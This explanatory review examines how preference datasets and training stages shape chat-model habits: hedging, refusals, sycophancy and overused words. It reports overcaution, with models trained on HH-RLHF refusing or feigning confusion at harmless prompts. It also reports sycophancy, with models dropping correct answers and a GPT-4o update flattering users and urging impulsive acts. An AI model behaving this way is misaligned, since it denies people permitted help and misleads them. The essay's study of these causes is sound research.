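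As with Markdown, some of the 21-point penalty on LMArena could reflect a preference for stronger models, if weaker ones use more disclaimers. Even so, training on these votes should make a chat model less noncommittal.

### Staying neutral on contested topics

Neutrality is the one kind of hedging that some judges clearly reward. PRISM's participants preferred a neutral tone, and a neutral discussion of religion gained 9 points. But declining to give a view on a controversial topic lost more points than asserting a definitive opinion, and saying nothing substantive about Israel and Palestine lost 18 points. The participants seem to have wanted models to discuss these topics without taking sides.

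The results don't support a more specific preference for presenting both sides. Movva and colleagues describe PRISM's participants as preferring multiple viewpoints, but the feature that measures whether an answer presents both sides' arguments had no effect on its win rate. Two other features have almost identical descriptions but opposite effects. Answers with a neutral, impersonal tone and no first-person opinions gained 5 points, while those with no personal opinions and a neutral, informational tone lost 8. These features must differ in some way that their descriptions miss, so no single figure should be given too much weight.

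PRISM is also an unlikely source of a habit found across many models. It is small, and the preference for neutrality in its data conflicts with the preference that Findeis and colleagues found among LMArena's voters, so mixing the two datasets would probably cancel much of it. Rosser and Lee's comparison with random deletion suggests that even examples that appear to teach neutrality may not be responsible for it.

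### Where unwanted caveats could come from

The best evidence therefore links preference data to overconfidence, which is nearly the opposite of the hedging that users complain about. Chat models that add caveats to everything seem to do so despite most of the labels in these datasets.

Preference data could still encourage caveats indirectly, through length. LMArena voters prefer answers without disclaimers when length is equal, but reward models often favour longer answers, and caveats are an easy way to add length. A chat model could therefore earn a higher reward by adding caveats that judges dislike. Researchers could test this conjecture by counting the caveats written by models trained on ordinary data and on data balanced for length. Reward models also tend to favour vague answers more than people do, which could have a similar effect.

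Other caveats express concern about harm rather than doubt about the facts. Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2 how to make sloe gin, a liqueur made by steeping berries in gin. The model warned that making it at home might be illegal and that some recipes contain toxic ingredients, then suggested buying alternatives. Yet crowdworkers rated Llama 2's answers as more assertive than those of other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this only preliminary evidence that preference training increases assertiveness, because the models differ in many other ways. The example at least shows that a model can sound confident about its facts and still be far too cautious about a harmless request. Preference labels that reward safe answers could produce this caution even if the people who gave them dislike admissions of ignorance.

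Some hedging also predates preference training. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the base GPT-3 model already used more weakeners than strengtheners, and it still did after supervised fine-tuning. A developer tracing the source of a model's caveats should therefore check the example answers used in fine-tuning as well as the preference pairs.

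## Do preference datasets explain refusals?

Developers want chat models to refuse some requests, so a refusal is a bad habit only when the request is harmless. Some models refuse harmless questions because the questions contain a word like "killing" or mention a particular group of people, which researchers call exaggerated safety. HH-RLHF is the obvious dataset to suspect because Anthropic collected its harmlessness data to make models safer, and developers have trained more than 200 models on the dataset.

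### What annotators chose in the harmless part

Good refusals are rare among the chosen answers. Chehbouni and colleagues labelled by hand a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 conversations in the harmless part. They found that 11.8% of the chosen answers were acceptable, 44.5% were failures, and the rest were harmful.

An acceptable answer doesn't have to look like a refusal. When a user calls old people dirty and a burden on society, the model replies that this sounds unfair and offers to talk about it. A failed answer can be nonsense, such as a placeholder given to a user who asked for a list of perverse words. In one pair where both answers are harmful, a user claiming to be a detective wants to pin a murder on a homeless man. The chosen answer suggests picking a homeless friend instead, and the rejected one suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing.

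These categories are partly a matter of opinion. Chehbouni and colleagues labelled the conversations themselves, giving each one a single label. When they relabelled 400 conversations, the totals barely changed, with 54 acceptable answers in one round and 60 in the other. But agreement on individual conversations was only moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore more reliable than any single label.

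Failed answers seem to be less common in BeaverTails, a larger safety dataset that other researchers built using HH-RLHF. Its own annotators judged 45% of the preferred answers harmful, about the same share as in HH-RLHF. But a classifier that Chehbouni and colleagues trained on their own labels marked only 19% of the harmless conversations in BeaverTails as failures, while failures make up 79% of the harmless chosen answers in HH-RLHF. The classifier makes mistakes, but probably not enough to produce a gap this large. A model that keeps claiming not to understand simple questions is therefore more likely to have learned this from HH-RLHF than from BeaverTails.

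But the hand-labelled figures cover only the chosen answers. If the rejected answers fail just as often, the labels don't favour failure. The regression by Movva and colleagues compares chosen answers with rejected ones. Answers lose 14 points when they engage with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing, and this feature is active in 9% of pairs. So the labels in HH-RLHF favour refusing dangerous requests, although they penalise uncertain and evasive answers in general.

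The harmless part of HH-RLHF may still reward evasion. Annotators there often had to choose between a failed answer and a toxic one, and they preferred the failed one. Movva and colleagues analyze HH-RLHF as one dataset, and the helpful part is nearly three times as large as the harmless part, so their figures could hide a preference for evasion in the harmless part.

### Training three models on the dataset

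To find out what models learn from these pairs, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They picked these small, old models because none had been through extensive safety training, so any refusals could be attributed to HH-RLHF. They trained each model on three versions of the data: the helpful part alone (about 118,000 pairs), the full dataset (about 161,000 pairs), and a filtered version without conversations whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They used one pass of imitating the chosen answers and two passes of DPO.

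They tested the models on XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023), which has 250 safe prompts, many containing words or topics that might make a model refuse, and 200 unsafe ones. Each model responded to every prompt 25 times. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model and type of prompt | Helpful part only | Full dataset | Without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, safe | 0.10% | 33.74% | 23.18% |
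| GPT-2 large, unsafe | 0.08% | 61.24% | 49.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B, safe | 0.08% | 16.00% | 17.17% |
| Pythia 2.8B, unsafe | 1.40% | 44.24% | 39.34% |
| OPT 2.7B, safe | 0.13% | 25.95% | 21.41% |
| OPT 2.7B, unsafe | 0.98% | 62.54% | 59.30% |

When trained without the harmless part of HH-RLHF, the three models almost never refused a prompt. When trained with it, they refused 44% to 63% of the unsafe prompts and 16% to 34% of the safe ones. The base models are an unlikely source of the refusals, because they have different developers and the same data changed all three in the same way. This is strong evidence that training on HH-RLHF can produce exaggerated safety, meaning refusals of safe prompts.

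But many of these "refusals" may not have been refusals in the ordinary sense. Chehbouni and colleagues counted them by searching the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "i am a computer program". One safe prompt was a question about how to terminate a contract. The Pythia model trained on the helpful part answered it, while the one trained on the full dataset responded with an apology, a statement that it didn't understand and a request to rephrase the question. GPT-2 also responded that it didn't understand when asked how Skynet wiped out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

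GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its answers after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on only the helpful part. Chehbouni and colleagues think failed answers among the dataset's chosen responses probably caused this. The models seem to have learned to avoid answering, sometimes by refusing and sometimes by responding as if confused, and the phrase count can't distinguish between the two.

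Avoiding the question did make the models less offensive. In a test with toxic sentence openings from the web, GPT-2 trained on the helpful part of the dataset wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 54% of the openings, compared with 16% after training on the full dataset. A model that has learned to say it doesn't understand will do well on such a test, even if it has learned nothing about which requests are harmful.

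### Refusals and identity groups

In HH-RLHF, "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in prompts from the harmless part, while "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in prompts from the helpful part. A model could therefore learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of a harmful request.

The filtered dataset was meant to test this, but the results are mixed. Removing the identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts by 10.6 points in GPT-2 and 4.5 points in OPT, but increased them by 1.2 points in Pythia. Refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, by 12.1 points in GPT-2 and 3.2 points in OPT. So the filtering made GPT-2 and OPT more likely to answer in general, but not clearly better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

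The filter removed about 6,700 pairs, or 4% of the dataset, but the study did not compare this with removing the same number at random. Some of the removed pairs came from the harmless part, and removing any pairs from that part might reduce refusals, whether or not they mention a group.

In a more direct test, Chehbouni and colleagues put each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe XSTest prompts about discrimination against real groups and compared the refusal rates. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people. It refused 30% of the prompts with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Since only the term changed, the model must have been responding to the term or to how it fitted the sentence. GPT-2 trained on the filtered dataset refused less often for almost all the terms.

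The differences between groups roughly follow how often the terms appear in each part of HH-RLHF, but the dataset may not be the only source. GPT-2 also learned from web text, where some groups appear in hostile contexts more often than others. These associations did not cause refusals by themselves, since the model trained on the helpful part hardly ever refused an XSTest prompt. But they could affect which questions a model refuses once it has learned to refuse.

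### Imitation or preference?

The experiment changed the data for both stages of training, so it can't show whether the preference labels caused the refusals. In the first stage, the models learned to imitate only the chosen answers. If the hand-labelled sample is representative, about 19,000 of the chosen answers in the harmless part were failures, or nearly 12% of all the examples the models imitated. The models could have learned to say they didn't understand from these examples alone, even if that response was just as common among the rejected answers.

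Researchers could help settle this by measuring refusals after the imitation stage and again after DPO. They could also run DPO twice from the same imitation-trained model, once with the original labels and once with the labels in the harmless part reversed. Any difference between the two final models would come from the labels, because both runs would use the same answers.

Evidence from the OLMo 3 models suggests that imitation matters a great deal in refusals. The models' safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning, not DPO. Rosser and Lee found that deleting selected fine-tuning examples rarely works better than deleting random ones, but refusal was the clear exception.

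Preference data can even weaken refusals that a model learned earlier, as mislabelled pairs did in OLMo 2. Xiao and Aranguri switched the labels on those pairs but kept the answers and the starting model the same, so their experiment, unlike the HH-RLHF experiment, isolates the effect of the labels.

### Voters who dislike refusals

LMArena's votes strongly discourage refusals. Movva and colleagues found that refusing the user's request lowers an answer's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. The refusal feature is active in 16% of pairs. Voters have good reason to punish a needless refusal. Crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues also gave much lower ratings to answers that refused reasonable requests.

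But voters also penalized correct refusals. In the pairs where the feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often supplied unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. Answers that avoided sexual descriptions or roleplay lost another 14 points, and this effect remained after Movva and colleagues removed the 8.8% of pairs in which either answer explicitly refused.

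Reversing the labels on 1,000 of these pairs raised a reward model's safety score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the original model had learned to rate unsafe answers above safe ones, while the corrected model chose the safe answer more often than chance. Random label changes couldn't easily explain this, because they would weaken the original preference and move the score towards 25%, but not far beyond it.

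This experiment is the clearest evidence that preference labels affect how a reward model treats refusals, because it had no imitation stage. The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Movva and colleagues didn't use it to train a chat model, but they cite earlier work in which training on LMArena data made chat models less safe, which fits the result.

The same labels affect the public ranking of chat models. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ratings with the reversed labels, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick dropped five places. A developer that wanted a high rank on LMArena would therefore have had a reason to make its model refuse less, even if it did not train on the votes.

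Among the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, HH-RLHF is unusual in rewarding refusals. PRISM's participants disliked answers that declined to discuss controversial topics, and PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators preferred definitive answers to hedging or refusing. If a developer mixed equal amounts of HH-RLHF and LMArena data, the reward model would probably penalise refusals overall, because LMArena's preference against refusals is stronger and appears in more of the pairs. It might still reward refusals of violent or illegal requests.

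So a dataset's purpose does not reliably predict its effect on refusals. HH-RLHF can make a model refuse too much, but if a chat model trained mostly on the other datasets does so, the excess refusals must have another cause.

### How often models refuse and how they word it

Even if preference data makes a model refuse more often, the wording of its refusals may come from somewhere else. Many studies can't separate how often a model refuses from how it words its refusals, because they identify refusals by their wording. For example, *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tests 16 models and counts an answer as a refusal if it begins with "I'm sorry", "as an AI", "I cannot" or something similar. A developer who changed only these opening phrases could appear to have made a model refuse less.

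A model may refuse more because it has become more likely to refuse in any words, or because it has learned one particular sentence. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) offers a way to tell these explanations apart. One model in the study used "Sorry, I can't do that." for every flat refusal of XSTest's safe prompts. Counting its refusals would not show whether it had learned anything more general than that sentence.

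The method measures the probability each model assigns to a fixed set of answers to 26 harmful requests, instead of letting each model write its own. The set contains the model's own most common refusals, those of other models, 24 ordinary refusals from another chat model, and answers that comply with harmful requests. If a model has learned to refuse in general, all three kinds of refusal become more probable. If it has learned a set phrase, that phrase becomes more probable and the other refusals become less probable.

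Applying this test to GPT-2 before and after training on HH-RLHF would show whether the dataset taught it to refuse or only to apologise. Researchers could also run the test after each stage of training. If a stock phrase became more probable during imitation and its probability changed little during DPO, it probably came from the example answers.

Imitation data is a good place to look for the source of stock phrases. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examines 256 examples from a safety dataset that Bianchi and colleagues released for fine-tuning. Most of the refusals in these examples open with a standard phrase and then explain the reason. A model that imitates them learns the phrase directly, whereas a preference pair in which both answers begin with "I'm sorry" doesn't train it to prefer that opening.

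*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed audit of refusals in public training data, also draws mainly on material other than preference pairs. It labels 8,650 refusals, more than half of them from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. Another 2,319 come from OpenOrca, ShareGPT and Alpaca. These three datasets consist largely of answers from OpenAI's models, so developers who fine-tune on them may copy OpenAI's refusals without using any of the same preference data.

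In their audit, von Recum and colleagues sort refusals by reason instead of wording. Their 16 categories fall into two groups: things a model should not do, such as revealing private information, and things it cannot do, such as drawing a picture without an image tool. The audit can't be used to estimate how common refusals are, because they gathered the refusals by looking for answers similar to known ones.

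The study by von Recum and colleagues shows that many refusals give no clear reason. When four people independently labelled 501 refusals, all four agreed on a category for only 27% of them. The sample deliberately included unusual refusals, which made agreement harder, but so did vague answers. The researchers considered a separate category for ethical objections but dropped it because so many refusals appealed to ethics alongside some other reason.

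### Shared data or each developer's own policy?

Released models also tend to give ethical reasons for refusing. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team. These included GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 as well as older models such as Llama 3.1. The 16 models complied fully or partly with 21% of the requests.

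GPT-5.5 sorted the refusals by whether the model cited an inability to help, a rule imposed by the developer, or an objection to the request itself. Its labels matched those of human annotators about 94% of the time. Most of the models usually objected to the request itself. They tended to refuse explicitly and describe the request as wrong, and they softened this mainly by offering a safer alternative. None of the 77 refusals that people labelled by hand contained a hedge, so a model that qualifies its ordinary answers can evidently refuse bluntly.

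This style differs from what GPT-2 and Pythia learned from HH-RLHF. Those small models often claimed not to understand a question, whereas the newer models showed that they understood it and objected. The comparison is imperfect because a small model may be unable to write a reasoned objection whatever its training data. Still, the wording is little evidence that refusals in current models come from HH-RLHF.

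The similarities between the 16 models don't require a shared dataset either. Any developer would probably want a model to refuse most of these prompts, and annotators at different companies may like the same moral tone. Li and colleagues also found that model families differed systematically in how they justified and worded their refusals. Separate policies or separate private datasets could explain these differences, and the study compares the models' answers without examining their training data.

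Developers can put a policy into a model directly. von Recum and colleagues describe a method that OpenAI published in 2024, in which a model checks simple statements about an answer, such as whether it contains threatening language. Developers combine these checks into rules for each kind of request, and the rules contribute directly to the reward. They can change which requests a model refuses by rewriting a rule, without collecting new human preferences. But OpenAI hasn't published its full production policy or the data it used, so outsiders can't tell how much of a given model's behaviour comes from such rules.

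Llama 2 is the released model with a documented link to HH-RLHF, through its safety reward model. Chehbouni and colleagues cite an earlier case study, by some of the same researchers, in which Llama 2's trade-off between safety and helpfulness was more pronounced for certain demographic groups. They later found a similar gap in GPT-2. But Meta also used its own safety comparisons, so the similarity is only suggestive evidence that HH-RLHF was the cause.

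A better test of whether policy explains refusals would compare the versions of one developer's model released just before and after a documented change in its rules. If refusals changed only for requests the new rules cover, policy would be a more convincing explanation than an old public dataset. Researchers would still need to know whether the preference data had changed at the same time.

Models can also pick up refusals from one another. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and finds that the first sentence of the reasoning largely determines whether they refuse. When asked about identity theft, a model complied if its reasoning began by trying to work out how someone might commit it, but refused if it began by noting that someone was asking how to commit it. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a second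 model. Both models were trained on answers from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and may have inherited the pattern from it, in which case they could share it without having trained on the same preference pairs.

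## Do preference datasets explain flattery and favourite words?

Chat models also tend to agree with their users' mistakes, a habit called sycophancy that no developer wants. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in five chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 said it had made a mistake on 42% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 98%, including questions they had answered correctly. The models also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the models often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet if asked.

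### What HH-RLHF's annotators rewarded

To see whether preference labels encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF, which is public. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more polite, and which agreed better with the beliefs the user had stated. A logistic regression then predicted the annotator's choice:

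P(A preferred) = σ(Σ αᵢ · φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if answer B has more and 0 if they have the same amount, and αᵢ is the feature's weight. The regression assumes at the start that each weight is close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, so a feature gets a large weight only if the data support it.

The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen, while a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%. This is surprising, because the features that Movva and colleagues found recovered only 30% of what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF. It probably helped that GPT-4 read the prompts as well as the answers. But GPT-4 may also have rated an answer more truthful or relevant because it seemed better overall, in which case the features partly reflect GPT-4's preferences.

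No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, even when Sharma and colleagues left out part of the data or dropped other features. In some of these checks an authoritative tone mattered more, which fits the evidence that annotators reward confidence. Annotators also favoured truthful answers.

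The result for agreement is weaker than it looks. The regression could not reliably separate agreement with what users stated from agreement with what they implied, so the published figure combines the two and compares them with individual features. The questions also did not separate agreeing with a user's beliefs from matching their preferences. If a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas and mentions a false belief about protein, a meatless recipe matches their preferences and endorsing the false belief matches their beliefs, but only the endorsement is sycophantic. The audit therefore shows that annotators liked agreement, but not how often they rewarded agreement with an error.

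### What Anthropic's private reward model rewarded

The study's other evidence about training comes from reward models that Anthropic has not released. The main one helped to train Claude 2. It learned from human judgements of helpfulness, including some from HH-RLHF, and from AI judgements of harmlessness, so its behaviour can't be attributed to the public data alone.

Sharma and colleagues first used this reward model to choose among up to 32 answers to each prompt, written by a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. They kept the answer with the highest score, so a larger set of answers meant stronger selection for whatever the reward model favoured. With more answers to choose from, the selected ones were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a wrong attribution, which suggests that the reward model did not favour all forms of sycophancy.

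During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, by contrast, biased feedback and repeated misattributions both became more common. In a separate run with another Anthropic reward model, also trained partly on HH-RLHF, biased feedback and agreement with wrong answers increased, while misattributions showed no clear trend. Only biased feedback increased in both runs. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether such increases come from the reward, the algorithm or both.

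The reward model could recognise honest answers to some extent. When the researchers started each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for the truth and the assistant agreed to give it, the same model chose less sycophantic answers.

In another test, on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. The comparison was lopsided because the corrections gave no details, while each persuasive answer was the one a related reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the user's error usually scored higher than the persuasive answers, but for the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time.

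Crowdworkers also usually preferred the corrections that came with explanations, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and couldn't look anything up, so when they chose the wrong answer, it had probably convinced them rather than flattered them. The HH-RLHF annotators judged their own conversations, so either persuasion or flattery could have affected their choices.

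### When agreement appears in open models

Open models let researchers check which stage of training produces the habit. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from before any chat training to the final release. They gave each version multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the hint changed the probability the model gave each option.

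Every base model already moved towards the option in the hint, and moved further when the hint came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Preference data therefore can't be the original source of this kind of deference. Later training changed the strength of these effects, but in 196 of 200 comparisons, the hint that moved the base model more also moved its released version more.

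Giving in to an objection has a different history. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every version with chat training gave them up more often than its base model did, at every level of initial certainty. (The base version of OLMo 2 stopped giving usable answers at this point, so it has no baseline.)

In Tulu 3, giving in to an objection was most common after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2, it was more common after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning, and more common still in the final release. GPT-4o judged the preference data for both models, so sharing a judge evidently doesn't guarantee the same effect on this habit. The test covers only multiple-choice questions and a single objection, and results might differ in a longer conversation.

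OLMo 3 seems to have acquired its sycophancy during DPO, but the responsible pairs are hard to find. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed up to 60,000 of OLMo 3's roughly 260,000 preference pairs, selecting them with the kind of matching that Xiao and Aranguri used on OLMo 2. This barely reduced sycophancy, although it worked for other behaviours. They attribute the sycophancy to the model that wrote the training answers, which passed it on through pairs with no obvious connection to agreement. With Tulu 2.5, a more conventional preference dataset, training on a subset selected for sycophancy did make the model more sycophantic. Counting flattering answers could therefore identify the cause in one dataset and miss it in another.

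### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy to a combination of changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably made the problem worse. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the company's first use of such ratings as an additional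 reward.

OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It also mentions changes to the model's memory and fresher data, and it doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs data, so the contribution of each change is unknown. Before the release, the company gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, which supports its account of users' tastes. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release.

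A thumbs-up rates a single answer instead of comparing two, so these ratings aren't strictly a preference dataset, but they can still teach a model what its judges like. They came from ChatGPT's own users, and no public record suggests that another developer trained on them. Paid annotators in 2022 and ChatGPT users in 2025 therefore seem to have rewarded agreement independently, so sycophancy, like the overuse of lists, can arise without a shared dataset.

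### Words that become common after training

Chat models also share favourite words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They found 21 words that had become much more common since 2020 for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. The most extreme was "delves", which rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words between 2020 and 2024.

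To test whether preference training could be responsible, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned to Llama 3.2, whose chat version had been through DPO. They gave the base and chat versions the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to continue:

| Word | Base version, uses per million words | Chat version, uses per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
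| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

Some of these increases start from very low counts. The base version used "nuanced" about once in 2.3 million words, while the chat version used it more than 100 times. The increase in "radar" is probably an accident caused by a few abstracts about radar. But the general pattern is hard to dismiss, because 28 of the 32 words that earlier research had associated with AI writing became more common in the chat version, even though much of that research was about ChatGPT and Llama comes from a different company.

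The comparison can't show that DPO caused the change, because the chat version had also been through supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward argue that supervised fine-tuning isn't known to cause word overuse, but this kind of training could teach a favourite word as easily as a stock phrase. Counting the words in OLMo or Tulu after each training stage would separate the two explanations.

They also tested whether people prefer these words. Llama wrote many versions of the same abstracts, and the researchers chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had far more of the words that training had promoted. After exclusions, 4,039 judgements remained from participants in African and Asian countries where English is widely used. Participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

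Even this small preference is less certain than the paper suggests. It is significant in a simple test that treats every judgement as independent, but the same people judged many pairs and the same pairs recurred. The regression that allows for this repetition puts the preference at 52.4%, with a test statistic of 33.2. That statistic compares the preference with zero, whereas chance would give 50%. It implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference is only 1.5 standard errors above chance, which is not significant by the usual standard.

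The effect also depended on the word. Participants chose the version with the wordier vocabulary 54.5% of the time in pairs without "nuanced", but 46.6% of the time when that version contained "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most. Neither study counted how often favourite words appeared in the chosen and rejected answers of a public preference dataset. The nearest equivalent is the slight preference for technical jargon in Skywork, which concerns a style of writing rather than particular words.

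### Did "delve" come from annotators' English?

A popular explanation for language models' frequent use of "delve", which the journalist Alex Hern presented in the *Guardian* in April 2024, is that the word is more common in the English of African countries where AI companies hire cheap labour. If so, Nigerian annotators, for example, could have passed on a word that is ordinary to them but odd to readers elsewhere.

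This explanation is right only if annotators from these countries supplied much of the relevant data, "delve" is more common in their English than in other varieties, and their work taught the model to use it. Technology companies often hire annotators in poorer countries, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about its annotators to establish how many came from where. It is also unclear what work they did. Annotators who write example answers can introduce their own vocabulary directly, while those who compare two answers can only favour words that a model has already written.

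Juzek and Ward checked the second condition using the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from different countries, and found no variety of English in which the 21 words were especially common. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties. "Delve" appeared 0.58 times per million words in PubMed abstracts from 2020. At that rate, a national sample would contain it once or not at all, so only a very large difference between countries would be visible.

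The experiments with raters don't settle the third condition either. In the first study, 201 people in India compared abstracts that ChatGPT had written with and without the favourite words. When "delve" appeared in the opening sentence, participants chose the version without these words about 58% of the time. They may already have learned to associate "delve" with AI, whereas annotators working before ChatGPT's release could not have. ChatGPT had also been told to include the words, which may have made those abstracts worse.

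The second study used mostly African participants, but it excluded every abstract containing "delve" or another of the best-known AI words. It also had no comparison group in Britain or the United States, so even a strong preference would not have shown that region mattered. Juzek and Ward suggest two other explanations that fit equally well. Hurried annotators anywhere might take formal vocabulary as a sign of quality. Annotators also tend to be young, and they might favour these words because most were already becoming more popular before chat models existed. The dialect claim could be true, but there is no good evidence for it so far.

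### How OpenAI traced its goblins

Developers can investigate a verbal habit much more directly. In late 2025, OpenAI noticed that its models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that the habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI first looked at where the word "goblin" occurred. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which could explain some of the difference, but not for goblins.

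The company then compared answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher. The answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may not have favoured the word itself, but a model could learn the word from this reward either way.

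Goblins also appeared for users who had never chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that their use increased by almost the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The reward applied only when the instructions were present, so the habit had apparently spread beyond them. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers for fine-tuning GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Earlier models had written some of the fine-tuning material, which would let a habit pass from one stage of training to the next.

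Outsiders could have counted goblins in ChatGPT's answers, but without access to the scores or the intermediate versions of the model, they might have blamed fantasy fiction in the training data or the tastes of annotators. Records of this kind might also settle the argument over "delve".

Even so, OpenAI doesn't report training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward. Mentions of goblins fell after it retired the personality in March 2026, but retiring it only removed the instructions from ChatGPT and didn't change what the model had learned. GPT-5.5 never had the personality and still used the words more than GPT-5.4, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after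 OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reprints the instruction. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Because it made both changes together, a later model that stopped mentioning goblins would support its account but wouldn't show how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from imitation.

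## Why do habits grow stronger than the data, and does correcting the data remove them?

Most preferences in these datasets are mild. In several datasets, the longer answer wins around 60% of the time, yet a model trained on such labels can end up writing longer answers almost every time. An idealised example shows that this can happen even when every step of training works as intended.

### A 60% preference, followed through training

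Suppose a model's answers differ only in length, and their lengths follow a normal distribution. Length is measured here in standard deviations from the starting model's average. Suppose also that judges choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time when it is one standard deviation longer. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward then rises by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, per standard deviation. Judges would choose the longer answer in about 61% of random pairs from the starting model, which is realistic.

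Reinforcement learning looks for a model that earns a high reward without drifting too far from the starting model. If π_ref is the starting model and β is the strength of the drift penalty, the ideal solution is

π*(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) · exp(r(answer)/β)

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a number that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. In this example, the result is another normal distribution with the same spread and a mean higher by 0.405/β.

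The strength of the habit depends on the training setting β as well as on the dataset. With the same labels, the average answer becomes 4.1 standard deviations longer at β = 0.1, and a new answer is longer than an old one 99.8% of the time. At β = 0.2, the figures are 2.0 standard deviations and about 92%, and at β = 0.4 they are 1.0 and 76%.

The reward model in this example is perfectly accurate. At β = 0.2, it correctly predicts that judges would prefer the new answer to an old one about 68% of the time. The habit grows because the easiest way to satisfy a 60% preference is to change nearly every answer.

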